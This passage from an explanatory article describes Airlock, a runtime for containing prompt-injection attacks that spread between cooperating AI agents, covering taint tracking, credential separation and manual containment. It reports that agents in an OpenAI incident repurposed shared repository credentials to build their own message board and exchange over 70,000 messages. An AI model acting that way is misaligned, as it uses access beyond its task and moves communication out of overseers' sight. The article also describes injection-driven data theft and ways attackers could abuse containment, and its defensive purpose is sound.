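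The alert may also flag a symptom, such as the reply agent's strange email, instead of the source, such as the message that caused it. Airlock can follow the graph backwards to look for the source. In all 36 runs with this kind of alert, it ranked the symptom first and the true source second. Containment that started from the symptom was clean in 27 runs but failed in all nine runs of one workload, where the source had also misled agents on other branches. Jing and colleagues make the general point that containment is difficult without diagnosis.

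False alerts could also make Airlock isolate healthy agents. Suppose a company connected it to a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless documents. If the company's agents read 1,000 documents a day, Airlock would quarantine healthy agents about ten times a day, along with every agent that had read their work. Some of its commands, such as removing a permission, are permanent. It would be safer for a weak alert to pause only outside actions until a person had checked the alert.

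Zhan and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to Airlock or target its controls. They include agents misled by injected text, provided the attacker isn't trying to evade the runtime. A determined attacker could, for example, finish the theft before any alert, which a single email can do. The attacker could also use containment to disrupt the company. If injected text persuaded an agent to write something suspicious in a file that every agent reads, the taint rule would mark them all, and full quarantine would shut them down. These attacks are inferred from the design, and nobody has tested them on Airlock. Nasr and colleagues' results with other defences are a reason to test them before relying on it.

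The guarantee also holds only if every message and action passes through a supervisor. A company can arrange that for agents on its own machines, but not for Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's servers, or for another company's agent that it reaches through A2A. The provenance graph would show that the other company's agent received a file and returned an answer, but not what happened in between. The image request in EchoLeak came from the employee's browser, which an agent runtime also wouldn't control.

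Even a complete graph records only what agents were exposed to, which may not have influenced them. Zhan and colleagues ran Airlock as an observer while three programming agents revised a document. An outdated copy got into the discussion three times, and Airlock marked 11 of 22 entries on the agents' message board as tainted. When an agent read a tainted entry to correct it, Airlock marked the agent as tainted too, and the coordinator had to recalculate 23 times during the repair. The researchers suggest letting a person declare repaired work clean.

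This problem is worse for a long-lived agent. Airlock doesn't clean memory, so the home assistant never gave another correct answer after a late alert. Responders would still have to clean its memory before it could be useful again.

### Why each agent needs its own credentials

Airlock can't take a permission away from just one agent if the agents share an account. Suppose the wholesaler's reply agent and stock agent both send email as "orders-bot". Removing that account's permission to email outsiders would stop the theft, but it would also stop the stock agent's orders to suppliers. The cost of the command would rise from 2 to 7, the sum of the costs of restricting each agent separately. The company could instead pause the reply agent at a cost of 6. The lowest-cost cut would then total 8 instead of 4.

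A shared account also makes the logs less useful as evidence. If the file store's log shows that "orders-bot" read the new summary at 10:04, an analyst can't tell which agent that was. To be safe, the analyst would have to treat both agents as tainted, and the unaffected one would lose its protection.

Microsoft's advice to give each agent its own identity solves most of this. Airlock goes further and issues a separate credential for each attempt at a task. If an agent is working on several tasks and only one has been exposed to the hostile email, responders can cut off that task alone. Airlock also needs separate credentials to calculate the least disruptive cut quickly. When several tasks share a credential, a single command affects them all, the commands may no longer nest, and the software has to use a slower method.

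OpenAI's incident in July shows what shared credentials can allow. According to Zhan and colleagues, the agents built their message board with shared credentials that they were entitled to have for a software package repository. After OpenAI wiped the repository, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. If the agents needed only to download packages, separate read-only credentials would have removed this channel without stopping the tests.

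Somebody also has to create a separate account for each agent, set its permissions and delete it when the company stops using the agent. A company with hundreds of short-lived agents would need software to do this. A company with five might need only an afternoon, and separate accounts are probably the most useful part of Airlock for it to copy.

### What a company can do without such a runtime

The taint rule needs no special software. If the logs record every task's reads and writes, with a time and a version of each file, an analyst or a SIEM query can trace an attack forward:

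```
tainted = the task or file that the alert names,
          with the time it became tainted

repeat until nothing new is added:
    for each log entry "task T read file version F at time r":
        if F is tainted and r is not before F became tainted:
            mark T as tainted from time r

    for each log entry "task T wrote file version F at time w":
        if T is tainted and w is not before T became tainted:
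            mark F as tainted from time w
```

The same table can hold messages between agents, treated as files with one reader. Saved notes belong there too, since a task may read one weeks later. The query will mark too many tasks as tainted, for the same reason Airlock does, but a list of 12 suspects is much better than a choice between one agent and all of them.

People take minutes to trace an incident rather than a fraction of a second, so something else has to prevent harm in the meantime. Blocking all protected actions was clean in every run of the main comparison and needed no provenance graph. A company can prepare to do this by sending all its agents' email, uploads and payments through one gateway with a switch that holds them. At the wholesaler, an analyst could hold all outside actions at 10:08, run the query, and release the stock agent's orders at 10:20. The stock agent could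 keep working during the hold, and its orders would arrive slightly late.

This is a manual version of Airlock's cautious start, with the hold first and the sorting afterwards. It suits work that can wait, such as purchase orders. It would be a poor choice for an agent that answers customers in a live chat, where a 12-minute silence is as bad as switching the agent off.

Once the query has identified the tainted tasks, the company can hold only their outside actions and let them keep running. In simulations where tainted agents did only their planned work, this did as well as the minimum cut in 839 of 840 runs. When tainted agents also started tasks and took actions of their own, the share of clean runs was 5.3 percentage points lower than with the minimum cut, because agents that kept working misled others. The company should therefore also pause tainted agents that can start other agents.

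A company can also limit the spread in advance by dividing its agents into groups with separate storage. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioned memory and separate privileges may stay effective longer than general prompt filters. Stopping a whole group is then a reasonable first response, but only if the groups really are separate. The 39 runs in which stopping a team failed suggest that a single shared file is enough to make this response fail.

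For agents built on A2A or LangGraph, responders can prepare a list of the tasks under each user's request, since A2A has no single command to cancel them all. After cancelling, they should check the mail server and other outside services for actions that still went through, rather than rely on the task's status. LangGraph can also pause before chosen steps and wait for approval, which is safer than returning to a checkpoint after an email has gone out.

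Tracing is worth testing before an attack. Someone can put a harmless marked sentence in a file that agents share, let the agents work for an hour, and then ask an analyst to list every task that read the file, using only the logs. Searching the agents' stored prompts for the sentence gives a second list. If a task appears only in the second list, it read the file by a route that the logs don't cover.
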